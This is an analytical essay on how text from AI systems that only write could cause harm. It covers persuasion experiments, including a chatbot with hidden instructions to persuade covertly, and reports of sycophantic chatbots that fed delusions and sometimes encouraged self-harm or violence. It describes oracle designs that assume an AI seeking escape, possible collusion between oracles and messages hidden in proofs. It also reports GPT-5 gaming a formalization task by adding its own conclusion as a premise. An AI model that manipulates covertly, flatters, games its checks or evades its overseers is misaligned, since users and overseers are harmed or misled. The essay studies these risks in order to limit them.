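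A second experiment that November used Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Across both experiments, Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least. Newer models have since replaced all of these, and the ranking may have changed.

The instruction to stick to facts didn't help every model. In the August experiment, it slightly helped Claude, Gemini and Grok but cut the effect of GPT-4.1 from 17.1 points to 12.7. Chen and colleagues used exactly the same instruction as Hackenburg and colleagues had in 2025, so packing in information doesn't work for every model, even if it describes the most successful conversations fairly well.

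### Moral questions

People may hold moral judgements more firmly than their views on matters such as tuition fees. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl tested whether AI-written advice could change moral judgements in *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (2023). When they asked ChatGPT whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five, it sometimes argued that it is and sometimes that it isn't. They then showed people one of these answers before asking them to judge such a case. The advice influenced people's judgements even when they knew it came from a chatbot, and they underestimated how much it influenced them.

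The participants read the advice as a fixed text, which makes the experiment more relevant to observed-only systems than many later experiments. But it used an early version of ChatGPT and an invented dilemma in which the participants had nothing at stake.

Landes, Francis and Everett's newer finding is the title of their 2026 paper, *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*. Hackenburg and colleagues cite the paper as evidence that AI can change people's moral stance.

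Experiments on policy also touch on morality, since whether to raise the minimum wage is partly a question of fairness. But someone may change their mind about it after learning a fact about jobs, without changing their values. *AI的说服靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese news site Huxiu, criticises persuasion experiments for not distinguishing between correcting people's facts and changing their value judgements.

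The distinction matters for the hospital essay, which could surround its moral premise about the value of a year of life with thirty facts about survival rates and recovery times. If a large number of facts makes people more willing to accept the claims presented with them, readers might accept the moral premise almost without examining it. None of these experiments could test this, because none varied the facts and the moral premises separately.

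### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

People in most of these experiments were paid for their attention. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) studied how a chatbot could influence people while they used it for their own purposes. They built a chatbot with the usual features, such as web search and voice input, and 3,160 people spent four weeks getting used to it.

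For the next eight weeks, some participants used a version that followed a hidden instruction to argue against their existing view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everybody, whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. The other participants used an unmodified version. At the end, some of this second group had one conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

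Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, barely distinguishable from zero, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. Velez and colleagues estimate that in a vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month, the covert persuasion would have shifted the result by 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21.

Part of the explanation is that the chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations. After five weeks, just a third of the people with the covert version had seen a mention, so the researchers added an economics story and suggested topics to everyone's home page. Even so, 40% never saw a mention.

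But the rarity of persuasive conversations explains only a small part of the gap. For people who had at least one because of the hidden instruction, Velez and colleagues estimate an effect of 0.068 standard deviations, which is twice the overall figure but less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The covert argument was also shorter, with a median of 54 words on basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. Participants in the top third for openings in their earlier chats had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those in the bottom third, but their views moved no further.

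Timing probably matters too. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, but a covert mention might have been weeks old by the final survey. Among people who had an opening for the subject in the 24 hours before that survey, the covert version's effect was 0.099. These people may differ from the rest in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

In a separate experiment, the two models behind the chatbot did persuade people. A single conversation about basic income shifted people's views by 0.56 standard deviations with one model and 0.815 with the other.

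Users of the covert version were also more likely to think the chatbot was biased or trying to persuade them, and less willing to recommend it or keep using it. These differences were small, at 0.11 to 0.13 standard deviations, but larger than the change in political views that the instruction was meant to achieve.

An essay that argues openly for an age limit is very different from a 54-word aside, and the doctors who read it are already thinking about hospital policy. The covert condition is a better guide to what could happen if a log or daily forecast carried an occasional slanted remark. The experiment is fairly reassuring about the influence of such remarks.

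### Why elections have not shown the effect

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, found hardly any AI influence outside experiments, where it should be visible if AI can beat champion debaters. Campaigns in the 2026 US midterm elections spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans spent about 90% of this and lost badly, and polls in key races had underestimated the Democrats by about four points. One campaign sent voters text messages from a chatbot, and only 1.7% replied. Of those who replied, 10–20% stayed in the conversation for an hour or more, or about two or three in every thousand people contacted.

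OpenAI's first report on covert foreign propaganda made with its models described five operations, none of which drew much engagement from real people. Some of them used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

Tadepalli attributes the gap to the conditions of the experiments. Participants have volunteered their attention, and their willingness to take part suggests that they don't hold their views very strongly. Simon (2026) similarly argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them. Simon cites an estimate that AI costs between $48 and $75 per persuaded voter, including the price of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. That saving would be useful to a campaign but wouldn't transform politics. Huxiu mentions that only 73 of 8,000 people were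 willing to discuss politics with an AI.

Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. An advertisement may use AI only for its pictures, so we can't learn much from the spending about AI-written arguments. Many things besides advertising move an election, and a four-point polling error could easily have hidden a one-point gain for the Republicans. Velez and colleagues found only small effects, but they point out that effects of that size could matter in a close race. The replies to the chatbot's text messages are better evidence because they directly measure how few people will start such a conversation.

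Another objection is that experiments may underestimate what AI can do. Linch notes that ethics rules and practical limits keep researchers from drawing out a model's full persuasive ability, and the secret accounts on Reddit did much better than OpenAI's contractors had suggested. But Linch gives more weight to the lack of visible influence in the world. Linch's best guess is that AI is more persuasive overall than an ordinary person but less persuasive than an ordinary professional persuader, counting skills such as building relationships and holding an audience.

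In *Persuasion as Market Making*, Binder (2026) expects future systems to be much more persuasive without using trickery. Binder argues that the easiest way to persuade people is to find something that really is in their interest and show them the evidence. A sufficiently intelligent AI could be far better than any person at finding actions that benefit both the reader and whoever runs the system. This is reasoning about future models, not an experimental result. It also raises a concern for the hospital, because a proposal can benefit the system's operator and the administrators who read it while harming the patients.

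The argument about attention is convincing for mass politics. It is much less so for the hospital's system, which already has regular readers.

### What this means for a nightly essay

The best starting estimate is that a single static message shifts opinion by 6 to 7 points. This was measured in 2025, immediately after people read 200 words written by models that are now well behind the best. The experiments followed up only people who had conversations with a model, and those who talked to GPT-4o retained 36% to 42% of the original change a month later. If the effect of static messages fades at the same rate, 2 to 3 points would remain after a month.

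Longer essays could persuade readers more. If the rate of 0.30 points per claim held for written text, about ten extra claims would make a message as persuasive as a conversation, and an essay has room for them. But the rate comes from a correlation in live conversations, and readers can stop reading a long essay at any point.

It is also unclear whether reading a new essay every night would add to the effect of the earlier ones. The weekly surveys by Velez and colleagues showed no clear growth in the covert effect over time. *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* (2026) reports that people tended to stay close to their initial opinions even after repeated exposure to AI-generated arguments. But both studies involved exchanges with a chatbot, and neither tested a series of essays that approach the same conclusion from different directions.

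Doctors may be harder to persuade than the public on medical questions. In the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the AI's lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among people who knew more about the issue and 7.0 among those who knew less. That difference is small, and it doesn't measure the AI's total effect. A much more informative experiment would give some hospital staff a 2,000-word essay about a policy by a 2026 model, give others one by a professional ethicist, and ask everyone about the policy again a month later.

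## From a changed belief to a harmful act

We can't tell from an essay's average effect on opinion whether anyone will act on it. Suppose an essay moves each of its 100,000 readers 6 points towards a harmful view on a 100-point scale, and none of them does anything about it. A second essay changes the view of only one of its 100,000 readers, but that reader goes from total disagreement to total conviction and hurts somebody. The second essay's average effect is 0.001 points, so in a persuasion experiment the first essay's effect would be 6,000 times as large.

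### When one reader is enough

If N people read a text and each has a probability p of acting on it, independently of the others, the chance that nobody acts is (1 − p)^N. The chance of at least one act is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^N.

If p is 1 in 100,000, this is about 10% with 10,000 readers, 63% with 100,000, and almost 100% with a million.

The value of p here is invented, and measuring the real one would be very hard. No ethics board would approve a trial that ends when somebody gets hurt. The trial would also have to be very large. To be 95% confident that p is below 1 in 100,000, researchers would need about 300,000 people to read the text and none to act on it, which is roughly four times as many people as took part in the UK experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues.

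Readers are rarely independent, though. The danger may depend mostly on the text, which they all share. Suppose an essay has a 10% chance of containing a passage that raises p, each reader's chance of committing a harmful act, to 1 in 10,000, and that p is otherwise zero. The average p is still 1 in 100,000, so 100,000 readers would still commit one act on average. But the chance of at least one act falls from 63% for independent readers to about 10%, and if the passage is there, about ten readers will act.

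Readers also affect one another. News of one act may encourage the next, raising p as acts accumulate. A good rebuttal can lower p for everyone who sees it, and a friend can talk a reader out of a plan.

The formula also assumes that any reader can do the harm alone. This is often true of a member of the public, but less often of a hospital administrator.

### A large public

Most people who come to agree with a harmful conclusion do nothing about it. Acting takes effort and may be illegal, other people object, and the belief has often faded by the time an opportunity comes. AI persuasion did raise charitable gifts in the donation experiment, but giving cost at most £1 and the request came immediately. A serious act probably requires an unusual reader who is already desperate or aggrieved and finds a reason to go ahead in the text.

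Research on how the media report suicide is the best evidence that text sometimes affects such readers even when they can't reply to it. *Impact of Media Guidelines on Suicide-Related Reporting Quality and Suicides* (Scotti Requena, Arya and colleagues, 2026) describes effects in both directions. Prominent or detailed coverage can lead to further suicides, which researchers call the Werther effect, after a novel by Goethe. Stories of people who came through a crisis can prevent suicides, which researchers call the Papageno effect, after a character in a Mozart opera who decides to live.

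A systematic review led by Thomas Niederkrotenthaler found that suicides rose by 13% on average in the 28 days after reports of a celebrity's suicide. The University of Bristol calculates that in the UK, where 542 people a month died by suicide in 2018, such a rise would mean about 70 more deaths. That is about one in 940,000 of the country's roughly 66 million people. A survey of attitudes would miss a change that small, however many people it covered.

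These studies compare periods before and after a death, so they can't easily separate the effect of the coverage from the effect of losing someone people admired. Healthcare in Europe reports that the reviewers could not test causality and found no clear association between general reporting of suicide and suicide rates. *The Werther Effect, the Papageno Effect or No Effect?* (Domaradzki, 2021) reviewed 108 papers and concluded that the vast majority of research points to a causal effect.

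A better test would change the text and see whether the number of deaths changes. Guidelines for journalists come close to this. Scotti Requena and colleagues combined 15 studies from 11 countries and found that reporting improved in several ways after such guidelines came out. For instance, news items became 33% more likely to leave out the method. But only three of the studies counted deaths, too few for a firm conclusion. A causal effect seems likely, but its size is uncertain.

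This research also concerns news about real people, on television as well as in print. Such news may affect readers because they identify with the person who died, or come to see suicide as a normal response to difficulty. Neither explanation involves following an argument, so the 13% figure is a poor guide to the effect of a philosophical essay.

### An argument and a bombing

Another case is closer to the automated philosopher. Arguments against having children, such as David Benatar's, have had little effect on the average reader, but on 17 May 2025 a 25-year-old man bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California. The explosion killed him and injured four other people.

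According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Washington State Man Arrested on Federal Charges Alleging He Provided Material Support* (2025), the attacker's motive was an ideology that combined anti-natalism with "pro-mortalism". The department describes this as the belief that people should not be born without their consent and that non-existence is best.

Baumgartner (2025), in *Killing for Nothing*, traces how a philosophical criticism of having children hardened into this position. Anti-natalists such as Benatar argue that creating a life brings suffering into the world, while nobody misses the pleasures of a life that never began. Efilism, a fringe offshoot, extends this argument to all creatures that can feel and concludes that it would be better for all life to end. Pro-mortalists add that death is better sooner than later, even for those who have not chosen it. Benatar rejects the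 movement's more fascist elements.

The attacker left links to forums, videos and other writings. The Intercept (2025) points out that he directed people to figures more notorious or more obscure than Benatar. The maker of some of the videos denounced the bombing and, according to the Long Beach Post, said it was "clearly not my fault".

The man came across certain ideas, adopted them and then acted in their name, but this sequence doesn't show that the texts caused the attack. OPB's *Seattle man charged with supplying explosive chemicals to bomber* (2025) reports that he and his alleged accomplice met in online forums and bonded over the belief that people shouldn't exist. He had also recently lost a close friend who, according to the Long Beach Post, appears to have shared the ideology. Someone in that position may look for arguments that fit how they already feel. Officials have stated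 what he believed, but they haven't shown that he wouldn't have carried out the attack if he had never read or watched any of this material.

He also found company on the forums, which a log or a nightly essay can't provide. But readers can form a group around a text themselves, and the author may never hear of it.

### A vulnerable reader

A person in a mental health crisis may already be close to a harmful act, so a text could do harm just by confirming what the person fears or intends. Other people usually prevent the act, such as a relative who notices a change or a doctor who offers treatment. A chatbot that is always available can take up time the person would have spent with these people, and if its training rewarded flattery, it may agree where they would have objected.

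*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) studied 19 people who, by their own or their families' account, had suffered psychological harm from chatbots. The researchers had a language model label 391,562 messages and checked 560 of the labels by hand. Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages. More than 80% of the chatbots' messages contained signs of flattery, and in 21.2% the chatbots misrepresented themselves as sentient. When users revealed violent thoughts, the chatbots encouraged them in a third of cases. When users disclosed suicidal thoughts, the chatbots usually acknowledged their feelings, but in a few cases they encouraged self-harm.

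Many of the participants came from a support group, and the researchers left out logs with no sign of delusion. The percentages therefore describe severe cases, and we can't use them to estimate how common such cases are. The study also had no comparison group, so nobody knows which of these people would have become deluded without a chatbot.

In the logs, conversations tended to go on much longer after messages that expressed romantic interest or friendship, and a static log can't return that affection. People with delusions have included technology in them since at least 1919, when a paper described patients who believed that a machine was influencing them. Somebody could build a delusion around a static log too, but unlike a chatbot, it wouldn't reply and agree.

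Court records add detail about individual cases, but a complaint gives only one side's account. In a July 2026 suit described in Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*, a man with bipolar disorder alleges that ChatGPT drove him deeper into his delusions and encouraged a suicide attempt. That October, eight state attorneys general announced lawsuits against OpenAI, and *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reported five more by private plaintiffs.

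Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents the plaintiffs, filed one of the private cases over the death of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon. His father told KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster, that ChatGPT had led Mathias to believe that someone with his character was bound to suffer. He counted 32 uses of "eudaimonia" (an ancient Greek idea of living well) and "flourishing" in three sessions, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* (2026). Mathias had written about the suffering of "the flourishing mind" on the back of a painting.

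The painting suggests that an idea from the chats, or one he had brought to them, mattered to him offline. Counting words can't show where the idea came from or what part it played in his death.

In another case, a woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the attacker planned and had no duty to warn anyone. Because this defence mainly concerns OpenAI's knowledge and duties, it could succeed without the court ever deciding whether the text influenced the attacker.

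### What the large numbers measure

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed signs of psychosis or mania. It also estimated that 0.15%, possibly including some of the same people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent (The Star, 2025). With 800 million weekly users, this would mean about 560,000 people a week in the first group and 1.2 million in the second. OpenAI cautioned that such conversations are extremely rare and hard to measure (TechBriefly, 2025).

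These figures count ChatGPT users in trouble, not people ChatGPT has harmed. Among 800 million people, many would be in crisis in any given week even without chatbots. The figures are more useful as an estimate of how many readers a bad reply could endanger. Developers can make such replies rarer. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that work with more than 170 mental health experts led to 65–80% fewer responses that fell short of the company's standards.

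In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere tried to measure the effect on users more directly. They used Claude models to classify 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from a week in December 2025, looking for those that could give users false beliefs, replace their moral judgement with the AI's, or lead them to act against their own values. About 1 in 1,300 conversations (0.076%) had the potential to severely distort the user's beliefs.

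The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had happened. In 0.048% of conversations, or about 1 in 2,100, a user seemed to have adopted a distorted belief. Some of these users had ended relationships or sent confrontational messages because of it, and most still held the belief. In 0.018%, or about 1 in 5,600, users seemed to have acted against their own values. Typically, they had sent a message the AI drafted and then regretted it.

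Sharma and colleagues think these rates are probably too low, since people seldom return to tell a chatbot that they regret its advice. But classification errors could also make the rates too high. If the classifier wrongly flagged 1 conversation in 10,000, those errors would account for more than half of the 0.018%. The data also come from a single company's product, and the researchers could not follow users from one conversation to the next.

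When the AI distorted beliefs, it usually endorsed what the user already suspected and rarely made things up. If nobody has told an observed-only system what a reader suspects, it can match that suspicion only by chance, so these rates probably overstate the effect of a log or a general essay on a typical reader.

The study found no confirmed case of distorted moral judgement, but this is little reassurance about an automated philosopher, because the researchers could recognise such a case only if the user expressed regret in the same conversation. A doctor who accepts a bad argument for turning away patients over 80 has nothing to regret yet, and may be grateful for the argument. Users approved more than average of conversations in which they had apparently adopted a distorted belief.

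### A few readers with power

For an official or a system's operator, a harmful act may be an ordinary part of the job, such as signing a policy or approving a request for wider access. It is enough for them to think the AI's recommendation is probably right and to want a long meeting to end. They don't have to feel desperate, break a law or hold the new belief firmly.

Other people usually stop a changed belief from leading to a harmful act, as when Blake Lemoine's supervisor at Google dismissed his claim about LaMDA. Suppose five people at the hospital read the essay about patients over 80, and each independently has a 10% chance of accepting its conclusion. The chance of a policy change would be 41% if any one of them could make it alone, but 1 in 100,000 if all five had to agree. The real chance of all five agreeing would be higher, because colleagues who read the same essay tend to find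 the same passages convincing and may defer to whoever speaks first.

Repetition weakens this protection, so a small readership isn't necessarily safe. If five people each read a text every day, that makes 1,825 readings in a year. If any of them could act alone and each reading had a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to a harmful decision, the chance of at least one such decision would be about 84%. This again assumes that the readings are independent, although a reader who has rejected an argument forty times will probably reject it again.

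A log can influence its readers without containing any argument. Suppose the log from a hospital's ventilator monitor shows no missed faults for three months, so its operators decide to let the monitor silence alarms on its own. If the log omitted faults, they have given a dangerous system more control because of a belief that seemed too routine to question. A clean log also makes inspecting the ventilators seem like a waste of time.

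There is much less evidence about powerful readers than about the public. Sharma and colleagues mention that members of the UK's House of Commons appear to use AI to help write speeches, but their data come from consumer conversations. They didn't measure how often an official changes a decision because of something an AI wrote.

### When the reader is a program

The language model inside an AI agent also produces only text. Other software reads the text and carries out the instructions in it, for example by opening a web page or sending an email. The same model can therefore be output-only in one office and part of an agent in another.

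In a lawsuit against leading AI companies, several nonprofits rely on the distinction between agents and systems that only answer questions. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) defines an agent as a system that can "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", a phrase it takes from OpenAI. It alleges that agents acting without human control submitted a false report to the Philadelphia police and got around a paywall to reach Georgia's vote-count data. The allegations concern agents that had their own tools, and none involves an agent acting on an output-only system's log. But they suggest what could happen if somebody connected an agent to such a system.

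The connection may take only a few lines of code. A technician tired of reading the ventilator log might write a script that takes a machine out of service whenever the word "fault" appears. A single false line could then take a working ventilator away from a patient. In the formula for many readers, p is now close to 1, because the script acts every time the word appears, without checking whether the line is true.

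An agent is less predictable because it interprets what it reads. Suppose the hospital asks an agent to keep its admissions rules in line with the latest ethical advice and gives it the nightly essays. The agent might reject the age limit, or apply it before the doctors arrive in the morning. It might also mistake a sentence in an essay for an instruction. The system that writes the essays would be unchanged, and an inspector who opened its case would still find no network card. The inspector would have to trace where its text went to learn whether the system was output-only in effect.

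Having a person between the AI's text and the act doesn't always help. Sharma and colleagues describe users who sent the AI's messages word for word and later said things like "it wasn't me". An administrator who pastes the essay's recommendation into the admissions policy without reading it is no more of a check than the technician's script.

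## Limiting what the system is allowed to say

The hospital could prevent another essay on patients over 80 by letting its system choose only from answers that people have approved in advance. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, call this design a low-bandwidth oracle. They assume the worst case, in which the system is arbitrarily intelligent, would earn its highest reward by escaping, and could say at least one thing that would lead its users to release it. The designers therefore list the permitted answers, leaving out any that might be dangerous, and block everything else.

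Each answer also needs its own reward. The users act on the answer, see what happens, give the reward and end the episode, so later events don't affect the oracle's reward. An oracle that maximized its total reward over many questions could give a series of answers that are each harmless but dangerous together.

In one of Armstrong and O'Rourke's examples, L contains the companies on a stock exchange, and the oracle has to pick the one whose shares will do best over the next week. If its choice comes in place r, the reward is (|L| − r)/(|L| − 1), where |L| is the number of companies. With 32 companies, the reward is 1 for first place, about 0.74 for ninth and 0 for last.

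The reward can also depend on the users' opinion. To learn which of several research projects deserves money, the users could fund the oracle's choice alongside a random one, then reward the oracle for how much better they think its choice turned out. This makes the design useful for more questions, but the oracle would get as much reward for a project that merely impressed the users as for a good one.

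### Counting the choices

The length of the list, |L|, measures how much freedom the system has. A choice from the list carries log₂|L| bits, so each extra bit doubles the number of possible answers.

| Permitted output | Number of choices | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 2 | 1 |
| One of 32 options | 32 | 5 |
| One of 1,024 options | 1,024 | 10 |
| 1,000 words of ordinary English | A number with at least 990 digits | About 3,300 to 7,150 |

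The figure for English is based on a 1951 estimate by Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. He had people guess the next letter of a text and concluded that each character carries roughly 0.6 to 1.3 bits, because the earlier letters make most of the later ones easy to predict. A thousand words is about 5,500 characters, counting spaces. A system that didn't have to write normal English could fit several times as much information into the same number of characters.

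A reviewer could check 1,024 short answers, spending half a minute on each, in about eight and a half hours, but nobody could review every possible essay in advance.

The count measures how much choice the system has, not the length of the text or the harm it can do. If doctors wrote two 1,000-word leaflets and the system only chose between them, its choice would carry one bit. A yes-or-no answer also carries one bit, but a "yes" could be disastrous if the question was whether to switch off the alarms. The count must also include everything else the system can vary. An oracle that can answer yes or no in any minute of an hour has 120 options, or about 6.9 bits. Releasing every answer at a fixed time removes the choice of timing.

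Armstrong and O'Rourke also suggest estimating the length of the shortest dangerous message and allowing only shorter ones. This permits more varied answers but protects less well, because nobody has checked the individual messages and the estimate may be wrong.

### Answers that add up

Suppose the hospital's list contains 32 ways to save money. Testing the backup generator a month late is probably harmless, as is lending the spare batteries to another building that month. Doing both could leave the ventilators without power if the mains power failed. The reviewers approved 32 answers, but two questions allow 1,024 possible sequences of answers, and three allow 32,768.

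Armstrong and O'Rourke describe a case in which designers trust any message of up to 5 bits but want to ask a question with 1,024 possible answers, which takes 10 bits. They might ask one oracle for the first 5 bits and another for the last 5. This is safe if they can check and reward the first half before running the second oracle. If they can't judge either half until they have both, each oracle could supply part of a dangerous message, and both would gain if it worked. Questions therefore work best when users can split them into small parts and check each part separately.

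That rule protects against systems that pursue a reward together. It doesn't help if the generator and the batteries coincide by accident. To catch that, someone has to compare each new answer with the ones the hospital has already acted on. Small answers also add up. At 10 bits a day, a system produces 3,650 bits in a year, about as many as the low estimate for a 1,000-word essay.

An oracle that can only choose from a list can still make a self-fulfilling forecast, since investors may bid up whichever share it names. Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend asking questions whose best answer would be the same if the oracle had not answered.

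### What a bare "yes" leaves out

A yes-or-no answer to "Should the hospital stop treating patients over 80?" contains no anecdotes or clever transitions, but it also contains no reasons. A careful reader could notice that the essay treats an average as if it were true of every patient, whereas the word "yes" gives them no reasoning to check. No later event will show whether the answer was right, so the designers would have little basis for rewarding the system except the committee's approval.

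Removing the reasons from an answer may not even make it less influential. In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025) asked people whether it is right to push a stranger off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five others. Participants first read advice for or against pushing. Some saw ChatGPT's full argument, and others only its recommendation. The analysis covered 1,269 people.

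| Advice attributed to ChatGPT | Said pushing was right, after advice with reasons | Said pushing was right, after advice without reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Push | 70% | 77% |
| Don't push | 27% | 23% |

Neither difference between the columns is statistically significant. Among people who followed ChatGPT's advice, those who had seen the reasons rated it more plausible (4.31 out of 6, compared with 3.49 for those who had not), but seeing the reasons did not make people measurably more likely to follow it. Krügel and colleagues suggest that people facing a painful dilemma welcome any advice that gets them out of it.

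The session took about five minutes, though, and a committee with weeks to decide would probably ask for reasons. Even so, the hospital shouldn't assume that a one-word verdict is safer than an essay.

The hospital could instead use the oracle for facts. For example, it could ask how many years hip surgery adds, on average, to the lives of patients over 80, and have the oracle choose from five ranges. A statistician could check the choice against the records, and the committee would do the moral reasoning itself. Useful questions of this kind aren't easy to think of. A later online post, *Contest*, offered $350 for the best one to put to a low-bandwidth oracle.

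### Output that a machine can check

Designers can also let a system write at any length and accept only what a program has checked. This works best in mathematics. *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (Sarma and Hay, 2017) proposed treating mathematical software as a simple oracle for a single subject, and combining it with theorem provers to make its answers more reliable. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) explains that a formal proof is one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In practice a computer does the checking.

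The most striking example is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge proved it with the help of the company's AI, Claude, and published the result on 20 November 2026. The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify each step, so no reader had to find the steps convincing. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, reports that by the next day dozens of people had compiled the code and several independent checkers had accepted the proof. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) records that one of the checkers took less than 28 minutes.

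This removes the problem that makes the hospital essay dangerous, because better writing makes readers more likely to accept a bad argument but has no effect on whether Lean accepts a proof.

The checker itself has to be reliable. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls that AI models became very good at finding bugs in proof checkers in 2026, and that some people feared a system might exploit a bug instead of proving the theorem. Breitner had not seen an AI agent try this unless someone asked it to, but still wrote a checker with a formal proof of its own correctness. The communities used it to check the Riemann proof.

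Compiling a proof can also give a text-only system a way to act. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard describes isolating AI-written Lean code before compiling it, because such code could in theory delete files. The final checks avoided this risk by using an inert copy of the proof, which malicious code in the original could not reach.

*What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* points out that a valid proof could also hide a message to its readers. Passing on only the checker's verdict reveals just one bit of information, but mathematicians want to know why a theorem is true. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, notes that the checks don't explain the proof, which came with no readable paper. People will have to study the proof itself to learn from it.

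### What people still have to read

Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but people must judge whether the statement means what they intended. Buzzard gives a two-line attempt to state Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean. The theorem is that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. The Lean version looks right, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so no valid proof of it will compile. A mistake that made a statement too easy would be worse, because the proof would compile and people might think the system had solved the real problem.

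There is little to read for the Riemann hypothesis, because the whole claim is in two of the 175,187 files, according to *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, as a treemap*. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* goes through these files clause by clause. The main statement is that if the Riemann zeta function is zero at a complex number s, and s is neither 1 nor a negative even number, then s has real part ½. Without the exception for negative even numbers, the statement would be false, since the function is zero at −2.

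The statement makes an exception for s = 1, where the function has no value. Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere, so the definition assigns an arbitrary one there, about −0.977. David Loeffler's first version of the statement omitted the exception, and Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg pointed out the problem. Without the exception, the formal hypothesis would have been trivially false if the assigned value had happened to be 0. Experts had therefore examined the statement carefully before anyone proved it. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), by Loeffler and Michael Stoll, describes the work.

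Other statements need much more reading. The company Axiom has a checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem about the building blocks of symmetry. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important ones. He also found that for about 38 of 290 theorems that OpenAI released with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main result. OpenAI had never said that it did, but a reader who saw only "checked in Lean" could easily think so.

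### Moral arguments in a proof checker

A proof checker such as Lean would have caught one of the hospital essay's mistakes. The premise that patients over 80 gain fewer years on average doesn't support a conclusion about every patient over 80, so Lean would reject the step. To repair the proof, the system would have to add a premise that every patient over 80 gains fewer years than every younger patient who needs the bed. The committee could see at once that this is false.

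But Lean would accept the premise that a year of life is worth less at 85 than at 40, and it would also accept the opposite. Mathematicians mostly agree on their axioms, and the Riemann proof uses only three standard ones, but ethical disagreements are often about the premises. Even "benefit" has no agreed definition, and a system that defined it as years of life gained would settle much of the dispute before the argument began.

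AI systems can also add premises that nobody gave them. Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026), in *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, gave GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, two models from 2025, 303 logic problems in English to translate into Lean and solve. When a model translated and proved in a single pass, the researchers found no systematic cheating. When the models had to settle on the premises before starting the proof, GPT-5 sometimes added new ones afterwards. In 59 of the 105 cases that the researchers analysed, the new premise was the conclusion itself.

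A program can catch such additions by comparing the two lists of premises. Mistranslations are harder to catch. DeepSeek-R1 once turned "a design by Max" into a design that Max adores, and the language model that Kim and colleagues used as a judge missed the change. The hospital's committee would have to compare each formal premise with the English, or ask someone who can read Lean to do it.

Philosophers and computer scientists have formalized several moral arguments with similar tools. Alan Gewirth argued that anyone who acts for a purpose must, to be consistent, accept that all such agents have a right to freedom and well-being. *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories* (2019) reports that automated provers revealed hidden issues in this argument. *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* (2019) calls the issues minor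 and says the provers also helped fix them. The fixes make the argument more rigorous, but they can't show whether its premises are true, and philosophers have argued over Gewirth's theory for decades.

*Normative Conditional Reasoning as a Fragment of HOL* (2023) examines a puzzle by Derek Parfit about three populations. In A, everyone has an excellent life. A+ adds further people whose lives are worth living but less good. B has as many people as A+, all equally well off, with an average slightly above that of A+ but below that of A. Many people would accept these judgements:

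- A is better than B.
- A+ is at least as good as A, since adding lives worth living makes nothing worse.
- B is better than A+, since it has a higher average and is more equal.

If B is better than A+, and A+ is at least as good as A, then B should be better than A, which contradicts the judgement that A is better than B. This inference assumes that "better than" is transitive, meaning that it carries over from one comparison to the next. The software confirmed the contradiction and showed that it disappears without that assumption.

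A person could have worked that out by hand, but the software also tested weaker versions of the assumption. Under two of the paper's three definitions of obligation, the judgements are compatible if "strictly better" carries over but "equally good" doesn't have to. People still have to decide whether to give up a judgement or the assumption.

Software can also help by finding cases where an argument's premises are all true but its conclusion is false. *Bennett's Conjecture in Lean 4* (2026) uses this method on Spinoza's metaphysics. The hospital's committee could ask for such a case before it adopts an age limit, and the 83-year-old with the broken hip might be one.

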